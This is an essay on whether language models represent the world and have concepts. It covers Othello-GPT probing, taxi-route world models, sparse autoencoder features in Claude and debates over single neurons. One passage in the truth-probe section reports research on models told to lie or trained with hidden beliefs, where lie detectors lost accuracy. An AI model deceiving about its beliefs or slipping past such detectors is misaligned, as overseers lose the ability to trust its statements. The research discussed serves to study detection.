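Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière replied that language models can represent the world without having a body. They accept that the function of a model's inner states matters, but argue that posttraining can give those states the function of tracking facts. "The strawberries were blue" may be a good continuation of a children's story, but if someone asks what colour ripe strawberries are, people who rate the model's answers will mark "blue" down. This training favours inner states that help the model to get facts right.

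One objection is that the model's states may function only to track what people will approve of, because people reward answers they believe to be accurate. If they all shared a mistake about strawberries, the training would reward the model for repeating it. But children also learn colour words partly from their parents' approval, and we don't conclude that a child's word "red" means "what my parents call red". Engineers also train models on tasks with results they can check, such as writing programs that must pass a test, where the reward depends on whether the program works rather than on anyone's opinion of it.

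The reply therefore seems to defeat a general argument that chatbots' states can only be about words. It does not establish what any particular state is about, because training, like the pupil's lessons in adding 2, is consistent with more than one function.

Butlin's argument about GPT-3 also has a weak step. Suppose a system's only task is to continue a harbour's log of tide heights. Its output is only numerals, but it might predict them best by tracking the moon's position. A state that did this would have a function concerning the moon, even though the system's task concerned only text. Butlin could answer that the system might rely only on patterns in the numerals. That is possible, but one would have to look inside the system to find out which method it used, because the description of its task would not show this.

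### Rating words by smell and touch

Psychologists have asked thousands of people how strongly they associate words with each of the senses and with movements of different parts of the body. "Flower", for example, has more to do with smell than "justice" does. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Qihui Xu and colleagues gave language models the same kind of task. They compared the models' ratings of about 4,442 words with two existing collections of human ratings, one from 829 people and one from about 3,500.

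The models agreed most with people on dimensions that do not directly concern the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. They agreed less on the senses, and least on movement. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on dimensions related to vision. This is what we would expect if text conveys some parts of a conception better than others. The models with and without images also differed in other ways, such as how recent they were, but general improvement would not obviously help more with vision than with other dimensions.

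The study is weaker evidence about concepts. A person who rates how much she experiences "flower" by smelling can consult her memories, whereas a model has to estimate what people would say. A model that estimates badly is wrong about how people experience flowers, but it may still have learned that flowers grow from buds, attract bees and die without water.

The models were also from the generation of GPT-4 and the first Gemini, and many current models take in images. But a model that can take in images may not rely on them. Xie and Alanwar gave six models pictures and text that disagreed. As one source became more reliable, the models shifted towards it, but only 11 to 82% as steeply as an ideal observer would, and many of their answers copied the text.

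### What experience adds

The woman who has been blind since birth cannot recognise red things by sight, has no memory of seeing any, and lacks many ordinary beliefs about which things are red. She can still reason about why things have the colours they do, ask whether her blouse is red, and understand the answer. She has the concept of red, but because she has never seen colour, she lacks part of the usual conception of red and one way of applying the concept.

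Sighted people also differ more than they realise. Xie and Alanwar report a study that found that common nouns such as "penguin" had between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings among 100 people. Each person assumed that others shared their meaning. These seem to be different conceptions of the same birds, like the father's and the dermatologist's conceptions of rashes.

One could define "concept" more strictly. Shea treats it as a theoretical term that allows several definitions. A narrow one might require only the ability to recombine concepts freely in thought, while a richer one would include the ways people use concepts to draw on memory and the senses. But anyone who made visual experience necessary for RED would need a reason to treat colour differently from ultraviolet light, which people can think about without seeing.

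The fact that a language model has never seen red is therefore not enough reason to deny that it has the concept. The better reason for doubt is that its inner states might serve only to predict words, and if so, they could not be right or wrong about colours. Adding a camera would not remove this doubt if the model used the pictures only to predict their captions, because Butlin's argument would then apply to it just as it did to GPT-3.

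## Othello-GPT: a model trained on moves that keeps track of the board

No one could tell whether a system that predicts tides was tracking the moon without looking inside it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked inside a network with an equally narrow task. It outputs only the names of squares on an Othello board.

An Othello board has 64 squares and starts with four discs in the centre. Two players, Black and White, take turns adding discs. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times in a game, so a reader given a list of moves such as "F5, D6, C3" has to replay the game to find out who holds F5.

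Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board. An arbitrary symbol stood for each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc, and the symbols did not indicate that B4 and C4, for example, are neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 games, mostly or entirely from championships.

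The version trained on random games ranked an illegal move first only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. On the games left out, for which Block's lookup machine would have had nothing stored on its tape, this copy still ranked an illegal move first only 0.02% of the time.

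### Three tests for a representation

Making legal moves doesn't by itself show that the network keeps track of the board. With the petrol gauge, the needle carries information about the petrol, the driver relies on it, and if the car runs dry with the needle at half, the needle's error explains why. We can ask whether a state inside the network carries information about the board, whether the network uses that information, and whether its mistakes happen because that state is wrong. The last question matters because a representation has to be capable of being wrong. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses theories on which a representation must carry information and affect behaviour, and uses Othello-GPT as a case study.

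Li and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the state of each square from the network's activations. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Their best probe was wrong 1.7% of the time, while probes of the same kind on an untrained network were wrong about 26% of the time. The comparison with the untrained network matters because even that network preserves some traces of the moves, and a probe might work out part of the board from them.

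Some doubt remains because the successful probes were themselves small neural networks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the probe, rather than the model, might have computed the board. A linear probe, which only multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, could compute much less by itself, but Li and colleagues' linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time.

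Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that these linear probes had been trained on the wrong labels. Their best linear probe for classifying squares as black, white or empty was right about 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99.6% when they replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", meaning the discs of the player whose turn it is and those of the opponent.

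The difference arises because the players alternate turns. Suppose a combination of activations is high when a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and low when it belongs to the opponent. For a black disc, it will be high on Black's turn and low on White's. A probe for "black" would have to reverse its output for the same activations on alternate moves, which a linear probe can't do. The network's coding also suits its task, since the rule for legal moves is the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues warned that researchers can project their own preconceptions onto a model. In this case, describing discs as black or white, which is natural for people, made information that was easy to read look nearly inaccessible.

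The result has held up. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports that a linear probe of this kind was correct about 99.4% of the time across 58,000 positions. These figures are for single squares, so an error rate of 1.7% means about one wrong square per 64-square position.

### Turning over a disc inside the network

The network might carry this information without using it. To test this, Li and colleagues paused the network partway through its calculation and adjusted its activations until the probe indicated a different disc on one square, such as black on E6 where the real game had white. Then they let the calculation finish. Turning over one disc changes which moves are legal, because some moves no longer trap anything and others now do. If the network uses the information that the probe reads, the moves it predicts should be legal on the altered board.

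The network's predictions changed to match the altered board. If that board had eight legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's top eight choices and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, they found an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, they created boards that no legal game could produce, and the average was 0.06 errors. The network could not have learned the right moves for these boards from seeing them in training.

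The researchers had to repeat the change at several layers, partly because later layers could use information from the real game to turn the disc back. Nanda and colleagues found a simpler method. They added the direction for "mine", a fixed list of numbers, to the activations at each layer. This changed the disc's owner and gave 0.10 errors on average. Adding the direction for "empty" removed a disc and gave 0.02 errors. Such precise effects would be hard to explain if the network did not normally use these states to choose its moves.

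These interventions also provide some evidence about mistakes. The altered state doesn't match the real game, and the network makes the illegal moves that this error would lead to. But the researchers introduced the error themselves. Tracing mistakes the network makes on its own would be better, though it chooses an illegal move only once in 10,000 attempts.

### Many small rules

This evidence doesn't show that the network works out the board by a single method, or that it always needs the board. Contrary to what Nanda and colleagues expected, from about the thirtieth move the network often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in some games, it never got the complete board right. By then most squares are full, and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut might be enough. But altering a disc late in the game still changed the network's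 choices in the right way. The network seems to use more than one method at once, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59.

A 2024 study by jylin04 and others, cited in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), concluded that a model trained on Othello relies on "bags of heuristics" rather than a coherent model of the game. One such heuristic might be that if a player has just played A4, the opponent holds B4 and the player holds C4, then B4 changes hands. The same situation one row down would need another rule. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) used decision trees, flow charts of simple questions, to find individual neurons that follow rules.

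Local rules are compatible with a representation of the board, because the network could use them to compute it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes the model as first updating its representation of the board and then using it to predict moves. But the rules affect what we should say the network has grasped. A person who knows that trapped discs change colour can apply this anywhere, including on a larger board. If the network has only separate rules for separate places, nothing in it corresponds to the general principle. The network that added by rotation, by contrast, used the same procedure for every pair of numbers.

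### A taxi with a bad map

A model can also make good predictions with very little information. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

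They therefore proposed two tests that look more than one move ahead. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should identify continuations that are legal after only one of them. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed, scoring 0.98 out of 1 on the first test and at least 0.99 on the two measures of the second. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 on the first test. Part of this failure may be reasonable, since the order of moves in a human game could be evidence about who is playing and what they will do next. But when the researchers replaced one move in ten with another legal move, the championship version completed no more than 5% of its games legally, while the random-game version completed at least 97%.

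Their main example was a set of models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "southeast". The models almost always chose legal turns, and the researchers could usually use a probe to identify which intersection the taxi had reached. One model, trained on shortest routes, found the shortest route to new destinations 97% of the time. But when the researchers forced a detour on 1% of its turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to about two-thirds. Another model, trained on random routes, was much less affected by detours, but the map the researchers drew from its routes contained impossible streets and nonexistent flyovers. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real street map.

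Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the model trained on random routes and came to a different conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. To test whether the model used this information, they "teleported" the taxi when it was one turn from its destination, changing the model's internal record of its position to another intersection that was also one turn away, but in a different direction. The model chose the right turn for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. It never chose that turn without the change, and chose it in only 8% of cases when they substituted a random intersection.

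The researchers could then trace the model's mistakes. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation. On long routes unlike those in its training, the signal for the taxi's true position sometimes weakens, and signals for other intersections interfere with it. In about a quarter of illegal moves, a wrong intersection was the most active, and a turn that was legal there could be illegal at the taxi's true position. Removing the interference in these cases cut the probability the model gave to illegal moves by 80%. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of routes with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. These results show that many of the mistakes depend on a wrong or weak representation of the taxi's position, which is the kind of evidence that was missing for Othello-GPT.

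So the strange map drawn from the model's routes was poor evidence about the map inside it. To test whether the model had a good map but made occasional slips, Vafa and colleagues had added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, which produced a much neater map. But errors caused by confusing particular intersections would not be random. However, in the two taxi models trained on shortest routes or variations on them, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. Their map of streets in the better model was also imperfect. When they activated an intersection and gave the model a move, the correct next intersection gained the most activation for 76.6% of streets.

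### Planets without gravity

In a later study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, to see whether it would use Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force depends on the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. The forces it predicted fit no sensible law. The researchers searched for formulas to describe them and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass.

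Vafa and colleagues applied a related test to Othello. When they trained models further to report the board, the models often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. They suggested that the models recover "enough of" the board to calculate the next move. This is consistent with the probe results, because a network can contain accurate information about the board without relying on it when learning a new task. But it suggests that the information is less available to the model than a person's knowledge of a board would be, since someone who could see the discs would easily learn to report them.

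The result for planets may also be weaker evidence about transformers in general than it first seemed. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed part of the failure to how the earlier model received positions. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate symbols, so the model had to learn which positions were close together. They gave their own models ordinary numerical coordinates and added small errors during training to make the predictions more stable. A model that could use the last 100 positions encoded the dimensions of each planet's ellipse almost perfectly, while one that could use only the last two encoded the gravitational force instead.

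Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them, and in these experiments the model with the longer memory made better predictions. Predicting an orbit therefore does not require representing a force. Liu and colleagues used linear probes, so they showed that the second model carries information about force, but not that it uses this information.

### Probes for truth

In Othello, researchers know what is on each square and can check what happens when they change it. It is much harder to find out whether a language model represents a sentence as true. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) examined two methods that seemed to do this. Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on the activations produced by sentences labelled true or false. Burns and colleagues searched without labels for a pattern that assigned opposite truth values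 to a sentence and its negation.

Levinstein and Herrmann found that both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways. In particular, probes that worked on simple statements failed on their negations. A probe that has learned to recognise truth should classify "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is not in France" as false. A probe that cannot do this was probably detecting something that correlated with truth in its training examples, such as whether the words commonly occur together. The second method has a further problem, because truth is not the only property that a sentence can have while its negation lacks it. Often most people would say one and not the other, so a probe could satisfy the method's requirement by tracking popular opinion.

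More recent detectors have the same weakness in less obvious forms. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four methods on 31 language models that had been told to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. He then tested 13 models whose training had given them hidden beliefs that contradicted their statements. Every method that relied on activations or answer probabilities became much less accurate. A method that read the models' written reasoning did not, but it had an advantage because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify their beliefs. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) attribute the problem partly to flawed assumptions behind existing probes, and propose a probe that can give more than two verdicts.

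Language models may still have states that represent truth, despite these failures. Levinstein himself argues, with Goldstein, that the models do have robust internal representations. But a probe's accuracy on sentences like those it was trained on is weak evidence of what a state represents. The evidence from Othello is stronger, mainly because altering the model's internal state changed its predicted moves in the way that altering a disc on the board should.

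### A square and the concept of a square

The network trained on random games seems to represent what is on each square, at least in ordinary positions. Training kept the activation states that do this because they help predict legal moves, so it is natural to call them wrong if they indicate a black disc on E6 but the disc there is white. This counts against the general claim that a system trained only on sequences of symbols can represent only those sequences.

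Calling what the state represents "a square on a board" makes it sound more definite than it is. A computer program generated the random games, so there were no physical boards or discs for the network to represent. People playing the same game with 64 lamps could produce identical lists of moves, and training on those lists would produce an identical network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) therefore includes the convention that assigns each symbol to a particular square as part of its account of how the network's states correspond to the game. An externalist could say that this convention makes the states about squares. Without it, they seem to be about positions in a structure that boards and lamps could share.

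The labels "mine" and "yours" also wrongly suggest that the network plays for one side. It predicts moves for both players, and the researchers use "mine" for the discs of whichever player moves next.

Having the concept SQUARE requires more than having 64 states that each track one square. Othello-GPT meets the generality constraint only to a small extent. Researchers can combine "mine", "yours" and "empty" across the board in arrangements that no game could produce, and the network responds correctly. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and colours as distinct concepts, and finds that the directions for different squares share structure. Li and colleagues also found that the probes' weights for neighbouring squares formed a pattern somewhat like the board's grid.

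But Othello-GPT can only predict the next move. It cannot produce a question about whether a square is empty, work out what would follow if it were, or apply what it has learned about squares to chess. A child who knows what a square is can point to one on a tiled floor and count its sides. Nothing in the experiments suggests that Othello-GPT can do anything comparable, so its states are better described as representing the contents of particular squares than as a concept of a square. A large language model can use the word "square" in all these contexts, and the question is whether it uses the same internal state in each.

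## Features inside Claude: the Golden Gate Bridge and the opposite of "small"

The researchers who looked inside Othello-GPT had a complete list of what to look for, the contents of each square. Nobody has such a list for a language model. The model might have internal states for squares, for smallness, for a bridge in San Francisco, and for things no one has named. Researchers needed a way to find these states without deciding in advance what to look for.

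### Separating mixed signals

The thousands of activations at one layer of a language model define an arrow, or vector, in a space with thousands of dimensions, just as two numbers define an arrow on a sheet of paper. In some parts of the network, each activation is the output of a single unit, called a neuron. The obvious plan was to examine the neurons one at a time and see what each responded to.

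This plan mostly failed in early language models. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, the requests that browsers send to websites, and Korean text. Engineers call such a neuron "polysemantic" because it seems to have several unrelated meanings.

The usual explanation was that a network represents more things than it has neurons, by giving each thing a direction in the space instead of a neuron of its own. Engineers call this superposition. Two neurons, for example, can serve three features, A, B and C, if the arrows for the features point 120° apart:

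- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When a text involves only A, the two neurons have the values 1 and 0. To read off a feature, the network multiplies these values by the feature's own two numbers and adds the results. This gives 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. If the network treats negative results as zero, as many networks do, it detects only A. If A and B are both present, their arrows add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The network still detects the right pair, but each reading is half as strong as when A was alone. If all three features are present, the arrows cancel out, every reading is zero, and the network detects nothing.

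Superposition therefore works only when few features are present at once. Beckmann and Queloz point out that this is usually true of text, since a passage about the Eiffel Tower is unlikely to involve quantum physics. They add that the number of directions that barely interfere with each other grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

If a network mixes its features in this way, researchers have to separate them again. The standard tool is a second network called a sparse autoencoder. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer. They then train the autoencoder to turn each list of activations, *x*, into a much longer list, *f*, and to rebuild the original from it as closely as possible. In a simple version,

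f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

where *x̂* is the rebuilt list and the W's and b's are numbers that training adjusts. Training makes the following sum as small as it can:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part measures how far the rebuilt list is from the original. The second part penalizes every entry of *f* that is above zero, and the researchers choose λ to set the penalty's weight. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to describe each text using only a few entries, when it could otherwise copy the activations into its longer list. Each entry is a feature, and its numbers in W₂ give its direction in the language model's activations.

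Finally, someone looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and labels it. The calculation doesn't guarantee that a good label exists. The texts often have something recognisable in common, but not always.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a current model, and found millions of features. The most famous responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Beckmann and Queloz, it was active for the bridge's name, "the colored bridge in SF", texts in other languages, and pictures.

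This would also be true of a feature for bridges or for famous landmarks, so the researchers checked what else activated it. Similar bridges and other San Francisco sights activated it weakly, but it reached its highest values only for text or pictures involving the Golden Gate Bridge. Other features were more abstract. One for transport infrastructure responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes.

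The researchers then fixed the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model usually replied that it was an artificial intelligence and had none. The altered model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and suspension cables. It brought conversations on any subject back to the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version under the name "Golden Gate Claude".

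The experiment showed that the feature influenced what the model wrote. But it was a less precise test than turning over one disc inside Othello-GPT, which changed the predicted moves to exactly those that the new board allowed. A feature that only made the words "Golden Gate Bridge" more likely would also have made the model mention the bridge constantly, and a description of the cables would have followed naturally once the name was written. The pictures and the indirect descriptions are better evidence that the feature had to do with the bridge itself. An experiment that replaced one part of a thought and left the rest alone would be better still.

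### One calculation in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released the year before. They asked it to complete the sentence *The opposite of "small" is* in English, French and Chinese. The three sentences share no words, and the model might have learned each answer separately, as a tourist learns phrases from a book.

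To trace the calculation, the researchers trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, whereas theirs imitated the model's neurons at every layer, replacing them with 30 million features. This let them follow how some features activated others on the way to an answer. Because the imitation was imperfect, they treated the result as a hypothesis and tested it by changing activations in the real model.

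They found three parts to the calculation. Some features responded to the idea of smallness, some to the request for an opposite, and some to the language of the sentence. The features for smallness and for opposites were largely the same in all three languages, and activated shared features for largeness. The features for language then helped turn largeness into "large", "grand" or "大".

In the first test, the researchers suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms taken from an English sentence. The model then gave a word *similar* to "small" in the language of the sentence it was completing, whether French or Chinese. Next they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also taken from an English sentence, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. Finally they replaced the features for one language with those for another,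 and the model gave the same answer in the new language.

These results are hard to explain if the model had simply memorised a separate phrase in each of three languages. If it had only a French habit of writing "grand" after "contraire" and "petit", features from an English sentence about synonyms would have had no effect. The results also answer a doubt left by the bridge experiment, because a feature that only promoted the English word "hot" could not have led the model to the French or Chinese word for "cold".

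The sharing was incomplete, however. Of the 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three sentences, but only 10 had an important influence on the answer in all three. To measure sharing more generally, they compared the features activated by paragraphs on many subjects and by their French and Chinese translations. For each pair of versions, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in at least one. Scores were low in the first and last layers, where the model deals with particular words, and higher in the middle. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared a larger proportion of features than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the two European languages.

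The shared features for largeness were connected more directly to "large" and "big" than to the equivalent words in other languages, which depended more on the features for language. Lindsey and colleagues describe the middle of the model as multilingual, with English as the default for output.

To make the swaps work, the researchers had to activate the synonym features at six times their usual strength, although the answers began to change at about four times. An effect that appears only at unnatural strengths is weaker evidence about how the model normally works, but the threshold was much the same in all three languages. One important step, in which the features for opposites helped turn "small" into "large", went through a part of the model that their method could not trace. They also say that the method gave them a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried,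 and that their published examples are successes.

Even so, the study bears on Rey's example of people who think of cities with the words "city" and "ville", which Glock used against identifying concepts with symbols in the head. Claude is more like one bilingual person. Something that belongs to neither language lies behind both its "small" and its "petit", which is roughly what Fodor expected to find behind a person's words. But it is a group of features rather than a single symbol, and the researchers assembled that group by hand, choosing the features that most influenced the answer. The model also had features that seemed to respond only to the particular word. If Claude has an inner item that is its concept SMALL, nobody has yet said which of these features belong to it.

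### Back to single neurons

The case for training a second network depended on the belief that the first network's neurons were hopelessly mixed. Beckmann and Queloz had called superposition a working hypothesis that might turn out to be false, and compared it to the old theory that heat is a fluid. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the superposition hypothesis was mostly wrong.

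Nick Cammarata, who works at the company Goodfire, helped establish the theory. In 2020 he and his colleagues described a neuron in an image network that responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars, and it became the standard example of a neuron with unrelated meanings. When he looked at the pictures again, he noticed that they all contained a V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata later revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

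Cammarata thinks that most neurons that look mixed have grown outwards from one use. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which contains neither of those strings. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes a similar case from the essay. A neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to random-looking characters in web addresses and to some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr", and the Bengali fitted the pattern too.

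In a preliminary study of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% had two related jobs, and he and his colleagues did not yet understand another 2 to 4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in the older GPT-2 XL. thezvi observes that the 90% and 1.7% figures can't be compared directly. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports a closer comparison. When Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with newer tools, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons seemed to have one main meaning. The newer tools and standards evidently account for much of the improvement, since the network was the same.

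Other research supports this. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a description of a model's calculations in terms of neurons can be as compact as one in terms of an autoencoder's features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied in another model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's contribution therefore comes from the few occasions when it is strongly active, which are also the ones people find easiest to describe. But Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have unrelated meanings.

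Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the model's calculation. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that the model's knowledge of a fact is usually spread over many neurons, but that these neurons are generally related to the fact.

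One of their examples shows why a neuron with a single job need not correspond to a single concept. A neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the text concerns the author of the fourth Gospel, and also when it concerns John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. In one sense the neuron has a single job, because its output is the same in both cases. But that job concerns the name, and a person who thinks about both the evangelist and the program has two concepts that share a name. Similarly, the neuron for "pr" groups strings of letters, and the V-shape neuron groups things that nobody would otherwise put together.

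Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but thought that it did not change the larger picture much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports his complaint that Cammarata's standard for having one meaning is too loose. This is partly a disagreement about concepts. A neuron that covers "diy" and "do it yourself" has one meaning if we count by what the words are about, and a neuron that covers "iy" and "diy" has one if we count by spelling. Anyone free to switch between the two mid-explanation can find a single meaning in almost any neuron. Cammarata reasonably replies that the network groups things it uses in similar ways, and that an observer who sees no similarity may not have looked hard enough. But then a neuron may have a definite function that we would not call a concept.

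### Whether a feature is a concept

The word "feature" can refer to both an autoencoder's directions and single neurons with one recognisable function. Beckmann and Queloz argue that features serve the basic function of concepts, because they connect the many appearances of one thing. Besides the bridge feature, Beckmann and Queloz mention one for eyes that responds to the word for "eye" in several languages, to the colon in the sideways face ":)", and to computer code that draws an eye. A person who could recognise an eye in all these forms would be using the concept EYE.

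They also separate a feature from its activation. The feature lies in the model's weights, which make the model ready to respond in a certain way, and the activation is the response itself. This resembles Geach's distinction between a concept, which is an ability, and the particular judgments in which someone exercises it. Fodor could accept the distinction too, since a word that someone knows differs from its occurrence in a particular thought.

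Connecting appearances is a kind of sorting, which a parrot that says "red" can also do. The case for Claude's features is stronger because they also take part in something like inference. When Lindsey and colleagues prompted the model with *the capital of the state containing Dallas is*, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model also used a direct route from Dallas to Austin, but the swap shows that Texas was a real intermediate step. A feature that Claude used to add 36 and 59 also helped it work out that volume 36 of a journal founded around 1959 came out in 1995.

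So some features meet both of Sellars's requirements, responding to things under many descriptions and connecting with other responses. Someone who still denies that they are concepts might begin with the labels. A person or, more often, another language model chooses a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge". *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes the usual procedure. One model reads the texts that most strongly activate a unit and writes a description. A second model then uses the description to predict how active the unit will be on other texts. In the first large study of this kind, which covered the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Changing the model or its instructions can also change the description.

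Labels based on the strongest examples tend to be too neat. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a feature that researchers labelled "God" but that responded to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring texts, and sometimes to texts with no evident connection. For the neuron that adds "John", the automatic description of what activates it did not mention the name.

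Better labels are possible. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron before describing it. From the description alone, a model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. This test is fairly easy, since a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah. But the descriptions also allowed the researchers to produce texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion words and parts of words. That would be unlikely if the agents had merely read a pattern into the old examples. Even a bad label doesn't show that a feature does nothing definite, just as a foreigner's mistranslation of the father's word "rash" doesn't show that the father lacks the concept.

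A more serious problem is that the features themselves depend on the method. If researchers give a sparse autoencoder more entries, one feature may split into several. A feature for rashes might become separate features for nappy rash, heat rash and allergic rashes. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one, so that a feature for birds stays inactive for penguins because a penguin feature activates instead. Beckmann and Queloz mention both problems and say that researchers are working on solutions. Astral Codex Ten adds that different teams who mapped the same model got different results, and autoencoders can even find plausibly labelled features in networks with random weights.

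An autoencoder's features may therefore be like the contour lines on a map. Lines drawn every ten metres give true information about a real hill, but someone chose the ten-metre interval, and the hill itself has no set number of lines. But if concepts are items in the head, as Fodor thought, there should be a fact about how many a thinker has and where one ends and the next begins.

The people who build a network choose how many neurons it has, and researchers who study it later take that number as given. Cammarata reports that a single neuron in a small image network may cover many kinds of car, while larger versions have separate neurons for particular kinds. The larger network can probably still respond to cars in general by using many neurons together, so it would be strange to conclude that it had lost the concept CAR. If it does respond this way, any concept CAR it has is not a single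 neuron. Similarly, a dermatologist who distinguishes forty kinds of rash still has the concept RASH, and nobody expects to find it in one of her brain cells.

There is also no settled theory of how activations are related to concepts. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, call the question unresolved and propose an answer. They suppose that hidden factors such as topic, tense and sentiment shape what people write. Under certain assumptions, including that a text almost completely reveals its factors, they prove that a model's activations are approximately a weighted sum of the logarithms of the factors' probabilities, given the text. On this account, the activations reflect the probability that a text is, for example, in the past tense. That is closer to a judgment that a concept applies than to the concept itself. The account also assumes from the start that concepts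 are factors people can recognise, so it can't show that a model divides things up the way people do.

### Recombination and other systems

Shea begins with the elements that people freely recombine when they deliberate, and asks what else goes with them. Lindsey and colleagues' swaps are some of the best evidence that Claude's features recombine. In each of three languages, the model could produce a synonym or an opposite for "small", and an opposite for "hot", including when the researchers forced the combination. But they changed one part at a time, and a handful of successful swaps is far from the general ability that Evans described. Recombination also seemed to have a limit. When the researchers replaced Texas with a place that was not an American state, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly, perhaps because these fitted less well into that chain of reasoning.

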